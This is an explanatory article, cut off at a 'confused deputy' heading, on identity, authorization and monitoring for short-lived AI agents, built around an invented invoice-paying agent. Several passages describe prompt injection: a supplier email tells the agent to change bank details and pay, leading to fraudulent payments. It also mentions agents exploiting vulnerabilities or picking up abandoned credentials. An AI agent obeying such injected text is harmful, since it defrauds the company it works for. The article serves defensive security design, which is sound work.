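# Continuous integrity checks and policy enforcement for short-lived, adaptive AI agents

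## User accounts, access tokens and AI agents

Access control is the branch of computer security that determines which people and programs may read, change or operate which resources. Organisations built most of it around accounts, which are lasting records that belong to an employee, a contractor or a program with a fixed job. They now also run AI agents, which are programs that repeatedly use a language model to choose the next action and carry it out through tools such as a mail reader, a database or a payment service. An agent may exist for only minutes and change its behaviour in response to what it reads. Continuous integrity checks and policy enforcement help organisations control an agent while it runs. The checks repeatedly verify that the running software is still what the organisation approved, and enforcement blocks any action that breaks the organisation's rules. Both reuse much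 of the technology that already protects ordinary accounts.

### How an ordinary account works

Suppose a clerk joins the department that pays a company's suppliers. On her first day, someone checks her identity, and an administrator creates an account that lets her, for example, read invoices and prepare payments but not approve them. The account makes her a principal, a party to which a system grants rights and attributes actions. A program can also be a principal. The one that copies the company's files every night can have its own account, so that if it deletes something, the log will show its name rather than an administrator's.

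Registration also ties the account to at least one thing the clerk can later use to prove that the account is hers, such as a password, a phone app that produces one-time codes, or a small hardware key. Proving this is called authentication. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines three levels of it in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). At the lowest level, a password of at least 15 characters is enough. The middle level requires two separate factors, such as a password and a code from a phone. The highest also requires a cryptographic key that nobody can copy out of its device. A higher level gives the company more confidence that the person logging in controls what it tied to the account, but no information about her intentions.

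Logging in again before every click would be tiresome, and NIST expects that it would drive people to workarounds, so services use sessions. After the login, the service sends the clerk's browser a session secret, a random value of at least 64 bits that is usually stored in a cookie, and the browser sends it back with each request. With an ordinary cookie, the service treats anyone who holds the secret as the clerk until the session ends. NIST recommends a new login after at most 30 days at the lowest level and 24 hours at the middle one, and requires it within 12 hours at the highest. Idle sessions should end sooner, after an hour at the middle level and 15 minutes at the highest. The stated purpose of these limits is only to confirm that the user hasn't walked away without logging out. A service may also monitor the session for signs of fraud, such as an odd location or a changed typing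 rhythm, and require a new login or end the session if it finds them.

A session suits a person using a browser, but a program acting on a user's behalf usually gets an access token instead. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, gives the example of a user who wants one company to print photographs she stores with another. To avoid sharing her password with the printing service, she logs in at an authorization server that the photo company trusts and approves the request. The server then issues the printing service a token.

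The token is a credential, meaning data that proves an identity or carries a right. Here it carries a right with a limited scope and lifetime. Handing over the password would have been much worse. A later draft, IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2023), explains that a user who has shared her password with several services can shut one of them out only by changing it, which shuts out all the others as well. A token does not always involve a user. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard that both drafts revise, already provided for programs that obtain access on their own behalf.

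An access token can outlast the login that produced it. NIST warns that a token may stay valid long after the user has left the application, and forbids services from treating a token alone as evidence that the user is present.

Authorization is the separate question of whether a principal may take a particular action. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS, breaks this question into the principal, the action, the resource and the conditions. For example, a rule might allow the clerk (principal) to prepare (action) payments in the company's ledger (resource) if the supplier is on an approved list (condition). A policy is a set of explicit rules like this one. A principal can pass authentication and still fail authorization, as when the clerk logs in properly but tries to approve her own payment.

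Accounts need upkeep because people change jobs and leave. The usual reference in US government work is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of security measures. Its measure on accounts, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, requires an organisation to review them at a set frequency and to tell account managers within a set time when a user leaves, transfers or no longer needs the same information. A related measure, which appears in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 MODERATE AC-6(7)*, requires the organisation to check periodically whether each role still needs its privileges and to remove those it doesn't. The catalogue leaves each organisation to set the intervals, so a company that reviews every month and one that reviews once a year can both comply.

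For the last step, removal, another entry in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* requires the organisation to disable accounts that have expired, belong to nobody, break its policy or have sat unused for too long. The organisation again chooses the deadline for doing so. When an account is deleted, NIST also requires the organisation to promptly invalidate the credentials the user logged in with. If the clerk logs in through a central identity provider, that provider and each service she reaches through it manage their sessions separately, so ending one session does not necessarily end the others.

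### Decision points, enforcement points and zero trust

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), another NIST publication, divides authorization between two components. The policy decision point determines whether to allow a request. The policy enforcement point, which sits on the path between the principal and the resource, then lets the request through or blocks it.

When the clerk presses the button that prepares a payment, her request goes to the enforcement point, a gateway in front of the payment system. The gateway passes the request to the decision point, where a policy engine checks it against the rules and other information, such as the state of her laptop. The engine grants or denies the request and logs the decision. A second part of the decision point, the policy administrator, then sends the gateway a command to open or close the connection and generates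 any token the session needs. In some products, the engine and the administrator are a single service.

An enforcement point cannot control what happens beyond it, so its location matters a great deal. Rose and colleagues compare it to an airport security checkpoint. Every passenger passes through it, and afterwards all the passengers, staff and crew near the gates count as trusted. They call such an area an implicit trust zone and want to make it as small as possible by moving the checkpoint closer to what it protects.

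Corporate networks used to have very large zones of this kind. A firewall surrounded the network, and a user who had logged in on the inside could reach many systems, as could an intruder who had got past the firewall. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a security group, publicised the case against relying on the perimeter. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust" for the alternative, in which an organisation designs its defences as if an attacker were already on the network.

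A good deal follows from that assumption:

- A request from the office network has to meet the same requirements as one from a café.
- Access to one resource does not open another, and each grant covers only the privileges that the task needs.
- The decision can depend on the present state of things, including the software versions on the requesting device, the time of day, reported attacks and the user's past behaviour.
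- Checking continues after the session has begun. A time limit, a request for a new resource or unusual activity can each trigger a new round of authentication and authorization.

So, in principle, a single login is no longer enough to justify trust in everything that follows. How often the organisation should check again is less clear. Rose and colleagues define zero trust as making a decision on each request, but their third tenet grants access for each session, and they accept that the requester may have been evaluated "sometime recently". They also describe their tenets as an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach, and expect most to combine zero trust with perimeter defences. That forecast seems fair, since as late as March 2026 the Coalition for Secure AI described traditional identity systems as "authenticate once, trust for the session".

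Rose and colleagues count applications and other non-human entities, as well as human users, among the subjects that request access under zero trust. The model therefore covers a program that pays invoices.

### An invoice agent and one turn of its loop

The running example from here on is an invented agent, with invented numbers, that the clerk's company uses to handle suppliers' invoices. Each running copy, or agent instance, runs for 12 minutes and makes one tool call every three seconds, or 240 in all. It reads emails from suppliers, may make payments of up to 5,000 euros each, and may start helper agents and give them part of the work.

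The Coalition for Secure AI describes a similar agent that reads invoices from a document store, extracts the supplier, amount and due date, compares them with purchase orders, and proposes payments. Below a strict limit, it triggers the payment itself. It may call on separate agents for exchange rates or fraud scores. A sample rule in the same paper allows a payment if the amount is at most 5,000 (the paper gives no currency), the supplier is on an approved list, a risk score is below 70, and the agent is working for someone with the accounts-payable analyst role.

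What happens inside such an agent is a loop. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe it in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force. (The draft is work in progress and not a standard; its writers come from companies that include Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and Okta.) They treat an agent as a workload, which is the engineers' word for a running program, and one that can have an identity of its own. Suppose the invoice agent has just fetched an email in which a supplier bills the company for 1,840 euros. One turn then goes as follows:

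1. The program around the model assembles the context, which is everything the model has in front of it at that step. It includes the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, the task, and the results of earlier calls, among them the supplier's email.
2. The program sends the context to the model.
3. The model returns output that proposes a tool call: look up the purchase order whose number appears on the invoice.
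4. The program executes the call. It contacts the order system, authenticates itself, and requests the record.
5. The order system returns the record, and the program adds it to the context for the next turn.

The model might propose a payment of 1,840 euros on the next turn and a reply to the supplier on the turn after that. The loop stops when the model's output marks the task as complete or when a rule in the program, such as a time limit, ends it.

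The model only produces text, and the surrounding program turns some of that text into actions. Designers can therefore intervene in two places. The first is where credentials are stored. Kasselman and colleagues insist that the model must have no access to them, so that no output can contain a password or token. In the invoice agent, the program keeps the payment service's token outside the model's context.

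The second is the gap between proposal and execution. An enforcement point there, or directly in front of the tool, can hold the proposed payment while a decision point considers the same four elements as for the clerk: the invoice agent is the principal, paying is the action, the company's bank account is the resource, and the conditions include the limit of 5,000 euros. That limit allows a payment of 1,840 euros but not one of 6,000, regardless of what is written in the invoice. The Coalition for Secure AI wants such checks at every step and again at the final tool, so in its example the payment service enforces the limit and the list of suppliers.

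Prompt injection is possible because much of the context comes from outside the company. It is text in the material an agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. The supplier's email might contain, below the invoice, an instruction to replace the bank details on file and settle the balance today. The company meant the email as data, but the model receives it in the same context as the company's own instructions, and its next output may be a call that changes the bank details. The attacker needs no account, password or token, because the program makes the call with its own valid credentials. Keeping those credentials out of the context does not prevent this. The Coalition for Secure AI's first example of failure is almost identical. An invoice agent with broad rights in the financial systems follows an injected instruction, alters supplier records and makes fraudulent payments, all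 under a technical account that several users share.

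## How agents differ from static accounts

When an email containing injected instructions leads the invoice agent to change a supplier's bank details, the account controls have all worked as designed, because the agent had permission to make the change. But those controls rest on assumptions about account holders, and the agent is short-lived, adaptive and autonomous. Organisations have long known how to manage the many programs and people that have only one or two of these properties.

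### Short-lived, adaptive and autonomous

A principal is short-lived if it normally ends before the organisation's routine controls check it, so the term is relative to how often those controls run. A principal that lasts twelve minutes is short-lived relative to a monthly account review, but not to a check that runs on every tool call.

A principal is adaptive if what it reads while running can change how it responds to the same input, even if nobody has altered its code or settings. Before a run, the company sets the agent build, which consists of the model version, the surrounding program, the system prompt, the tool list and the configuration. The build stays the same for the whole 12 minutes, but every call adds to the context, so the same invoice may lead to a payment in one run and a query in the next.

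Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that identical inputs can also produce different outputs, partly because the software picks words with some randomness. Adaptation poses a different security problem because it lets whoever writes the input steer the agent's behaviour, whereas randomness makes that behaviour less predictable.

A principal is autonomous if it chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, without a person approving each step or a programmer fixing the order of steps beforehand.

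A system can have one of these three traits without the others. A serverless function is a small piece of code that a cloud provider starts when a request arrives and stops when the code finishes, often within seconds. It is much shorter-lived than the invoice agent, but it follows the steps its developer wrote. A spam filter that retrains on the messages users report is adaptive, because in March it may send the same message to the junk folder that it delivered in January. But it can only deliver messages or send them to the junk folder, and can't reply to them.

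The clerk is adaptive and autonomous. She learns, believes some of the emails she reads, and decides how to get through the day's invoices. But she stays for years and can be held accountable. She can explain what she did, and the company can warn her, dismiss her or take her to court. An agent has no legal personhood, as Otsuka and colleagues note, so the person or organisation behind it has to answer for what it does.

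### Three conditions that account controls depend on

The argument against leaving agents to ordinary account controls has four premises:

1. A check at registration or login justifies later trust only if the subject stays much the same afterwards.
2. A standing set of permissions is safe only if the organisation can roughly predict how the holder will use it.
3. Reviewing and removing access limits damage only if it happens before most of the damage.
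4. A short-lived, adaptive and autonomous agent satisfies none of these conditions.

If all four hold, the controls that protect the company from a careless or dishonest clerk are much less effective against its invoice agent.

Adaptation breaks the first condition. The clerk is the same person on Friday whose identity someone checked on Monday, and the nightly file-copying program runs the same code until someone installs a new version. The invoice agent's build also stays the same, so a build check would pass in both the first minute and the eleventh. But by the eleventh minute, the agent's context contains emails from outsiders, which also influence its next action.

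*Beyond Human Identity* (Mukhija and Gupta, 2026) describes an agent that buys cloud services. Its request is legitimate at 9:00. By 11:30 the company may have cancelled the project, or an altered prompt may have changed what the agent is trying to do, but the original approval is still valid. The altered prompt is the new problem, since a human buyer can also hold an outdated approval after a project is cancelled.

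An agent's abilities can change as well as its aims. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) observe that these abilities depend on the available tools as well as the model. If a company approves an agent to read calendars and the agent later gains access to a payment tool, it can do far more than the company approved, although nobody has deployed new code. Surapani and colleagues call this tool-set drift and recommend requiring a new approval whenever a tool is added or its description changes.

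The second condition fails because agents act autonomously. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), ask how to establish "least privilege" for an agent whose required actions may not be fully predictable at deployment. Least privilege means giving a user or program only the permissions its task needs. They also ask how agents differ from microservices, small programs that each do one job inside a larger application. One difference is that nobody can list in advance what an agent's choices will require while it runs, as a developer can for a microservice.

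The company's administrator therefore faces a trade-off in setting the invoice agent's permissions. If they are too narrow, the agent gets stuck when a supplier bills in a foreign currency, because it can't look up the exchange rate. Broader permissions let it correct a supplier's record when the details really have changed, but an attacker can exploit the same access by putting malicious instructions in an email the agent reads.

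Agents' unpredictability also makes them harder to monitor. If the nightly copying program contacted the payment service for the first time, that alone would justify an alarm. Mukhija and Gupta argue that new behavior can't serve as the alarm signal for agents, because they routinely choose tools and sequences that nobody listed in advance. This seems right for small changes in behavior but too strong for large ones, such as an invoice agent trying to open personnel files, which falls outside even a flexibly defined job.

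The comparison also overstates how "predictable" people are in their use of permissions. Companies don't rely on that predictability, which is why they forbid a clerk to approve the payments she prepares. The second condition holds only roughly for human staff, and it depends a good deal on supervision and the fear of getting caught.

As for the third condition, an agent may be gone before anyone looks. If a company reviews its accounts every 30 days, the invoice agent could run 3,600 times in a row between two reviews. Even the 15-minute idle limit that NIST recommends at its strictest level is longer than a whole run. Suppose a monitoring tool raises an alert in the third minute and an analyst opens it ten minutes later. By then the run has ended, and the agent has made about 180 more tool calls since the alert. If a tenth of those calls were payments just within the 5,000-euro limit, the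 agent has paid out about 90,000 euros.

A short life makes an agent safer in one respect. If its credentials end when it does, it leaves no forgotten login for an intruder to find. Kasselman and colleagues treat short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation, which means withdrawing a credential before it expires. But expiry only deals with an agent that has finished its work. If an agent goes wrong halfway through, the company needs to act within minutes. It also has more reasons to act than with the clerk, whose access should change when she moves to another job or leaves. The reasons Surapani and colleagues list include a cancelled workflow, a changed prompt or model, a leaked credential, corrupted memory, an abnormal pattern of calls and a detected injection.

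### What the combination adds

Each property on its own has an established remedy, and each remedy depends on the absence of one of the other properties.

Reviewing the serverless function's code and permissions once is enough, and nobody needs to watch the individual copies because they all run the same instructions. A single review is not enough when the copies adapt, because approving the invoice agent's build doesn't establish what a particular instance will do after reading a particular email.

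The company limits what the spam filter can do, so however badly someone corrupts its training, the worst result is mail in the wrong folder. An autonomous agent with access to email, supplier records and a bank account has no such natural limit. The company can impose one, but a tight limit removes much of the reason for using an agent.

Correcting a clerk's behavior takes time. A new employee has a probation period, a supervisor who gets to know her work, and a reputation to lose. The invoice agent is gone after 12 minutes. Otsuka and colleagues point out that, by default, agents can lack memory that persists between interactions. The next instance may therefore start with no knowledge of what the last one did or of any reprimand it received.

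The company can keep the logs of every run and judge the build by its record, much as it would judge an employee. Ten thousand clean runs are good evidence about how the agent treats ordinary invoices, but much weaker evidence about how it treats an email written to make it misbehave, because the attacker will look for an input that the clean runs never contained.

The argument counts against one-off vetting, standing permissions and periodic review, but not against an enforcement point that checks every payment, because that check works without assumptions about how long the agent will run or what it will do next. Zero trust had also given up the first condition in principle by 2020, when NIST described its architecture. The properties of agents could therefore justify either a new kind of identity system or stricter use of the existing one.

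### Workload or new kind of principal

Kasselman and colleagues take the second view. They treat an agent as a workload, and cloud operators already start and stop workloads in great numbers and issue each one a short-lived cryptographic identity. They propose a way to combine existing standards, with no new protocols. One of them writes in IDPro's *Assembly Required* that "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." He complains that proposals for "agent identity" kept reinventing token formats and credential lifecycles that already work at a very large scale. Each reinvention takes effort and risks incompatibility with the others.

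The view has support within the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose workload identity working group adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. By September 2026, the group had replaced it with its own version. Adoption makes the draft a working document of the group, but it is still some way from being a standard.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, makes a more practical case. It draws on comments on the NCCoE concept paper and describes many of the problems with agents as ones that have troubled identity management for decades. People give agents their passwords. Developers leave long-lived keys in configuration files. Roles carry more permissions than the work needs. Agents run under a user's own account on a laptop, and the user approves so many requests that he stops reading them. This is the strongest point on that side, because a company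 that gives its invoice agent the clerk's password has a serious problem that it can solve without any theory of how agents differ from other software.

In the same post, though, NIST accepts that agents work at a speed and scale far beyond people, may try several unpredictable routes to a goal, and may exploit vulnerabilities or pick up abandoned credentials on the way. It adds that short-lived agents need equally short-lived credentials and permissions. Its claim is mainly that organisations should fix the old faults before they invent new systems.

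On the other side, Surapani and colleagues name four properties that distinguish an agent's identity from that of an ordinary program:

- An agent interprets a goal and decides which operations are relevant to it, so the name of the application is too little to tie a credential to.
- Short-lived agents combine with one another, and their actions have lasting effects.
- The range of possible actions depends on the tools available at the time.
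- A request may pass through several agents and services before anything happens in the outside world.

Otsuka and colleagues compare humans and agents by what they are made of, how they persist, how others can verify them, and their legal standing. They conclude that extending human identity infrastructure to agents cannot work, and that designers must start from first principles.

That conclusion is stronger than their evidence. The workload view starts from identity for programs, not humans. Otsuka and colleagues themselves rate the two linked standards for it as production-ready, a rating they give no other entry in their comparison of standards, though they note that the two cover identity and not authorization. Their contrast on verification is also uneven, because it compares the fingerprints and faces that identify a person with the unstable behaviour of an agent. A clerk's fingerprint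 shows who she is but not whether she will steal, just as a running program's certificate does not show what it will do next.

Surapani and colleagues write, more modestly, that none of the security principles they apply is new and that the difficulty comes from the combination of failures in agents. The two camps therefore agree on more than their slogans suggest, and the remaining disagreement concerns one step. In the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, an agent receives a "mission", usually in ordinary language, which someone or something must translate into specific access requests. The draft leaves that translation out of scope. For the nightly copying program, a developer did the translation when she wrote the code. For the invoice agent, the model does much of it during the run, with a supplier's email in its input. The workload view is right about what it covers, but it leaves out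 this translation, which is where agents differ most from other programs.

A reader commenting on NIST's post points out that an organisation can lose track of whether work remains within the intent and authority it originally granted, even when it knows every identity and each individual authorization is valid.

Whether a difference is one of kind or of degree depends on what the agent is compared with:

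| Feature of the agent | Compared with an ordinary program | Compared with an employee |
|---|---|---|
| It lives for minutes | No real difference, since serverless functions live for seconds | Degree, but enough to defeat review by people |
| It acts fast and in many copies | No real difference | Degree |
| Its tools can change after approval | Degree, since programs also load plug-ins and updates | Degree, since duties change too |
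| It passes work to helpers | Degree, since microservices call one another | Degree, since staff also delegate |
| Text from outsiders can change which action it chooses | Kind | Degree, since fraudsters deceive clerks with similar emails |
| It can't answer for its actions | No difference, since the owner answers | Kind |

The distinction in the fifth row holds even though attackers have long sent ordinary programs malicious input that the programs then execute as commands. That is a bug, which the developer can usually fix by keeping commands and data strictly separate. An agent's model does not separate them, and the agent's purpose is to read outsiders' text and act on it.

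No row of the table shows a difference in kind in both columns. Agents are new in that they combine a program's speed, short life and lack of accountability with something like an employee's discretion and gullibility. It therefore makes sense to treat an agent as a workload for authentication. But the track record of ordinary workloads is falsely reassuring about authorization, because the developers of those programs decided in advance what the programs would do.

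Industry opinion is close to this position. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) covers replies to a separate request from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of NIST. The commenters widely agreed that agents pose novel threats and that the fundamentals of cybersecurity remain relevant but must be adapted. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), filers see NIST's digital identity guidelines as the foundation, but an incomplete one for agents. The telecoms company Ericsson describes agents as "new insiders", a term security staff otherwise use for employees. Many of these commenters sell security products, so their agreement is better evidence of where the market is going than of how large the threat is.

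### How organisations identify their agents today

The available surveys suggest that the old faults are common. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and Strata, a company that sells identity software, 44 percent of respondents said they used or planned to use static API keys for their agents, and 43 percent said the same of usernames and passwords. A static API key is a fixed string of characters that lets any program holding it call a service. Strata also reports 35 percent for shared service accounts, in which several programs log in under one name.

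Strata presents all three figures as current use, although the respondents' answers also covered plans. In the same survey, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 40 percent had agents in production and another 31 percent were running pilots or tests. An unknown share of the reported reliance on keys and passwords may therefore reflect trials and plans.

Another survey, which Security Point Break (2026) connects with Aembit, also a seller of identity software, asked under whose identity agents act. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* gives the answers:

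| Identity under which agents act | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| A dedicated identity for the agent | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The shares add up to 174 percent because many organisations use several methods. According to Security Point Break, 68 percent also said they could not very clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's.

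Both surveys rely on what respondents report about their own organisations rather than on direct measurements of agents, so a firm with one forgotten test agent on a shared account may count as much as a firm that runs thousands of agents properly. Companies that sell a remedy were involved in both surveys. The figures show that shared and static credentials are common, but not what proportion of agents use them.

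Shared credentials make finer controls difficult because those controls depend on identifying the individual agent. If ten instances of the invoice agent and two older programs all log in under one account, the log of a suspicious payment shows only the account, so the company can't tell from it which of the twelve made the payment. The company also can't block one of them without blocking the rest.

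### Where the NIST project stands

The NCCoE builds example systems in its laboratory from commercial products and publishes guides to them. Its concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, proposes doing the same for agents, starting from existing standards. The project would cover identification, authorization, delegation, logging, and tracking the data an agent receives. It would focus on agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation has more control, and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

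Booth and colleagues choose standards that lean towards the workload view, but their questions show that NIST has not settled the matter. They ask how AI agents differ from other software agents, whether the data describing an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether policies can change automatically when an agent gains new tools. They also ask what happens when an agent combines several sources, since a user may be entitled to see each source but not the combined answer.

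The NCCoE took comments from 5 February to 2 April 2026. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk scheduled for 10 November 2026, reports more than 600 formal responses and still calls the demonstration project "planned". The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the status as "Soliciting Comments". The centre has released a summary of the responses and now reviews feedback on a rolling basis.

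The page also uses the term "SI agents", where "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", instead of the concept paper's "AI agents". Both define the term in almost the same way, as systems that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. The new name therefore doesn't appear to change which systems the project covers, and the invoice agent would fit either definition.

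## Identity and delegated authority

A company has to give each agent an identity so that it can tell its agents apart in the log. It must first decide whether that identity refers to the running instance, the build, the role the agent fills, or the person it acts for.

Two copies of the invoice agent's build might run side by side, one for the clerk, who may prepare payments but not approve them, and one for her manager, who may do both. Or a single copy might be in the sixth minute of its run when the supplier of the language model switches to a newer version. The program around the model doesn't restart, but its next output comes from a different model.

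| What the identity names | Two copies with different users | Model upgraded during the run |
|---|---|---|
| The instance | Separates the copies, but gives no clue to what either may do | Stays the same and hides the change |
| The build | Same for both copies | Changes, so a payment may begin under one name and end under another |
| The role | Same for both copies | Stays the same and hides the change |
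| The person | Separates the copies, but not the agent from its user | Stays the same and hides the change |

A company can compute an agent's build, for instance as a hash of the model's weights, but this can only narrow the search to a group of agents. As Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, every copy of one release has the same hash.

It is best to name the instance, because only an instance name always identifies the program that acted. The build, role and user need to accompany the name as separate attributes, since a payment service can't evaluate an unfamiliar instance from its name alone. Keeping the build separate also lets the company update it after an upgrade without changing the name, so the log shows one continuous run with the change of build recorded.

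The draft by Kasselman and colleagues partly addresses this by requiring exactly one identifier for each agent, which stays stable for the lifetime of the workload identity. But "workload" can mean one running copy of a program or all of its copies, and operators of ordinary services often give every copy the same name because the copies are interchangeable. If they do the same with agents, the log again won't show who paid. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for platforms that host many agents per customer: the platform identifies each agent by a meaningless string and never reassigns that string to another agent. Without such a rule, a log entry from March could point to a different agent by April. Carleton's text is an individual proposal from an Anthropic employee and has no formal standing yet.

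### How an agent gets its credential

An identifier is of little use if any program can claim it. The usual remedy is a key pair. The agent signs messages with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. Others still need evidence that the public key belongs to this agent.

Kasselman and colleagues rely for this on two related sets of specifications. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is already in wide use for ordinary programs. Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) is the Internet Engineering Task Force's more general model, and SPIFFE identifiers fit within it. Under either, the invoice agent would get its identity roughly as follows:

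1. **Start-up.** The company's platform starts the instance, which holds no password or key yet. A secret stored in the build would be the same in every copy.
2. **Posture assessment.** A provisioning service gathers signals about the instance and its surroundings, such as the machine it runs on, the configuration, and perhaps attestation, which is signed evidence about what is running and where.
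3. **Identifier.** If the signals satisfy the company's policy, the service assigns an identifier. In SPIFFE, this consists of a trust domain, such as company.example, and a path within it, such as payables/invoice-agent/7f3a.
4. **Key pair.** The instance receives a fresh key pair, which no earlier instance has used.
5. **Credential.** The service signs a short document that ties the public key to the identifier and sets an expiry time. It can be a certificate or a signed token.
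6. **Renewal.** Before the credential expires, the service assesses the instance again and issues a new one. If the company sets a lifetime of five minutes, the invoice agent renews at least twice in its 12-minute run.

The draft lets the assessment's signals influence which identifier the agent gets, which attributes its credential contains and how long the credential lasts, as well as whether the agent is approved. It leaves the choice of signals to each company, suggesting only that riskier uses may call for several independent ones. Two companies could therefore both follow the draft even if one checks the software's hash and the other accepts an operator's unverified statement.

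If the model version is among the signals, the next renewal will reveal the model upgrade from the sixth minute, by the tenth minute at the latest. Otherwise, the agent renews without difficulty. Ramil and colleagues observe that SPIFFE establishes which machine or container is running, but not which model weights. When a supplier hosts the model, the company can't inspect the weights and has to rely on the version label that the supplier reports.

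The agent can use its credential to open an encrypted connection in which both sides present certificates and prove that they hold the matching keys. This works less well through a proxy, which ends that connection and opens another, so the payment service receives the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's. WIMSE addresses this with a proof token, a small signed message that the agent creates for a specific request. The token contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the agent's credential, so a copied token is hard to reuse elsewhere.

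SPIFFE is mature, but the scheme for agents is still being developed. The IETF's WIMSE working group calls its version of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Slides from a July meeting of the group list seven underlying WIMSE documents, all still drafts.

The IETF minutes of that meeting also record that one participant opposed adopting the draft because it conflated the definitions of agent and workload. Another doubted that every agent is a workload, and asked whether something that holds only a client name and a secret would count. This doubt is serious for agents that the company doesn't run, because its provisioning service can inspect an instance on the company's own platform but not one on a supplier's server.

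### Keeping credentials away from the model

The draft bars the model from holding credentials because anything in the context can reappear in the output. The model proposes a call containing the amount and the supplier's number, and only then does the surrounding program attach the token or signature and send the call.

Credentials are hard to keep out of a model's context when the agent has a tool that can run commands or read files on its own machine. The model can propose a command that prints the program's configuration, and if a token is stored there, it enters the context as an ordinary tool result. A company that gives agents such tools needs to hold the credentials in a separate process or gateway that the tools can't reach.

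It also helps to use credentials that are useless when copied. A certificate is one example, because a thief would also need the private key. Static API keys lack this protection, and the draft calls them an "antipattern" for agent identity. Many access tokens have the same weakness, though they expire sooner.

### Tokens that name the user and the agent

So far the agent has only its own identity. To act for the manager, it also needs delegation, which means she gives it some of her authority. As with the photo-printing service, she approves the request at an authorization server. The server returns a one-time code, which the agent exchanges for an access token while authenticating with its own short-lived credential.

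In the common token format, `sub` (for subject) identifies the manager and `client_id` identifies the agent. Other fields specify the service that should accept the token (`aud`, for audience) and what the token permits (`scope`). Kasselman and colleagues require the receiving service to use both identities in its decision. The company can therefore limit the agent to actions that are permitted for both the user and the agent. If the manager may approve payments of up to 50,000 euros but the company limits the agent to 5,000, her copy of the agent can pay only up to 5,000. The clerk's copy can't make payments because she has no right to approve them that she could delegate.

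The draft requires the agent to turn a user's click on "approve" in the agent's own window into a grant from the authorization server before these rights can be extended. Otherwise, the only evidence that the user gave permission would come from the program requesting it.

Now suppose the manager's agent starts a helper to look up a purchase order. The helper needs a token as well, and OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force standardised in 2020 as RFC 8693, provides one. The helper sends the authorization server the token that represents the manager's authority, along with proof of its own identity, and requests a new token. The new one can contain an actor claim, `act`, which identifies the party now acting for the subject. Earlier actors can sit inside it, one within another:

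| | Manager | Invoice agent's token | Helper's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sub` | | Manager | Manager |
| `client_id` | | Invoice agent | Helper |
| `act` | | | Helper, with the invoice agent nested inside |
| Rights | Approve payments up to 50,000 euros, read all orders | Pay up to 5,000 euros, read all orders, for 12 minutes | Read one order, for one minute |

Each set of rights is contained in the one to its left. Engineers call this narrowing "attenuation", and Surapani and colleagues treat it as the defining feature of a well-formed delegation, even where the chain branches or merges. The token exchange standard allows attenuation but doesn't require it, so the company has to configure its authorization server to reject a helper's request for more rights than the agent had.

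Attenuation also limits each token separately, not the total. If the agent gave ten helpers the right to make payments of up to 5,000 euros each, no helper would exceed the agent's limit per payment, but together they could pay out 50,000 euros in a single round. Surapani and colleagues list bounds on such totals among the main unsolved problems.

RFC 8693 also requires a service to base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, and to treat the nested actors in the actor claim as information only. An auditor can see that the invoice agent came between the manager and the helper. But even if the payment service's operator no longer trusts the invoice agent, the standard doesn't let the service reject the helper's request merely because that agent appears earlier in the chain.

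Without an actor claim, the helper's request could look as if it came from the manager. RFC 8693 calls this impersonation and permits it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South et al., OpenID Foundation, 2025) recommends explicit delegation instead, so that each agent can be distinguished from the user it represents.

Helpers can also be indistinguishable from the agent that started them. At the July meeting of the IETF group, Karthik Rampalli described helpers that use that agent's credentials, so every request appears to come from it. Another participant asked how helpers could share a credential that requires proof of a private key. A helper on another machine can't unless someone copies the key. But a helper in the same program as the main agent may be able to use the agent's key directly, and then the signature doesn't show which of them made the request.

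The payment service may itself consist of several small programs that separately screen for fraud, update the ledger and contact the bank. If they pass the agent's access token along, an attacker who finds it in a log file can start a new payment for a larger amount. To prevent this, the payment service exchanges the access token for a transaction token, which contains a unique transaction number, the identities involved and details such as the amount of 1,840 euros. The transaction token expires quickly, and nobody can use it for a second payment or a different amount.

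Transaction tokens mostly work within one trust domain, though there are proposals to extend them. They protect the agent's original request from later tampering, even if that request was already wrong. For example, if instructions injected through an email have already changed the bank account for a payment, the token preserves the wrong account.

### The confused deputy

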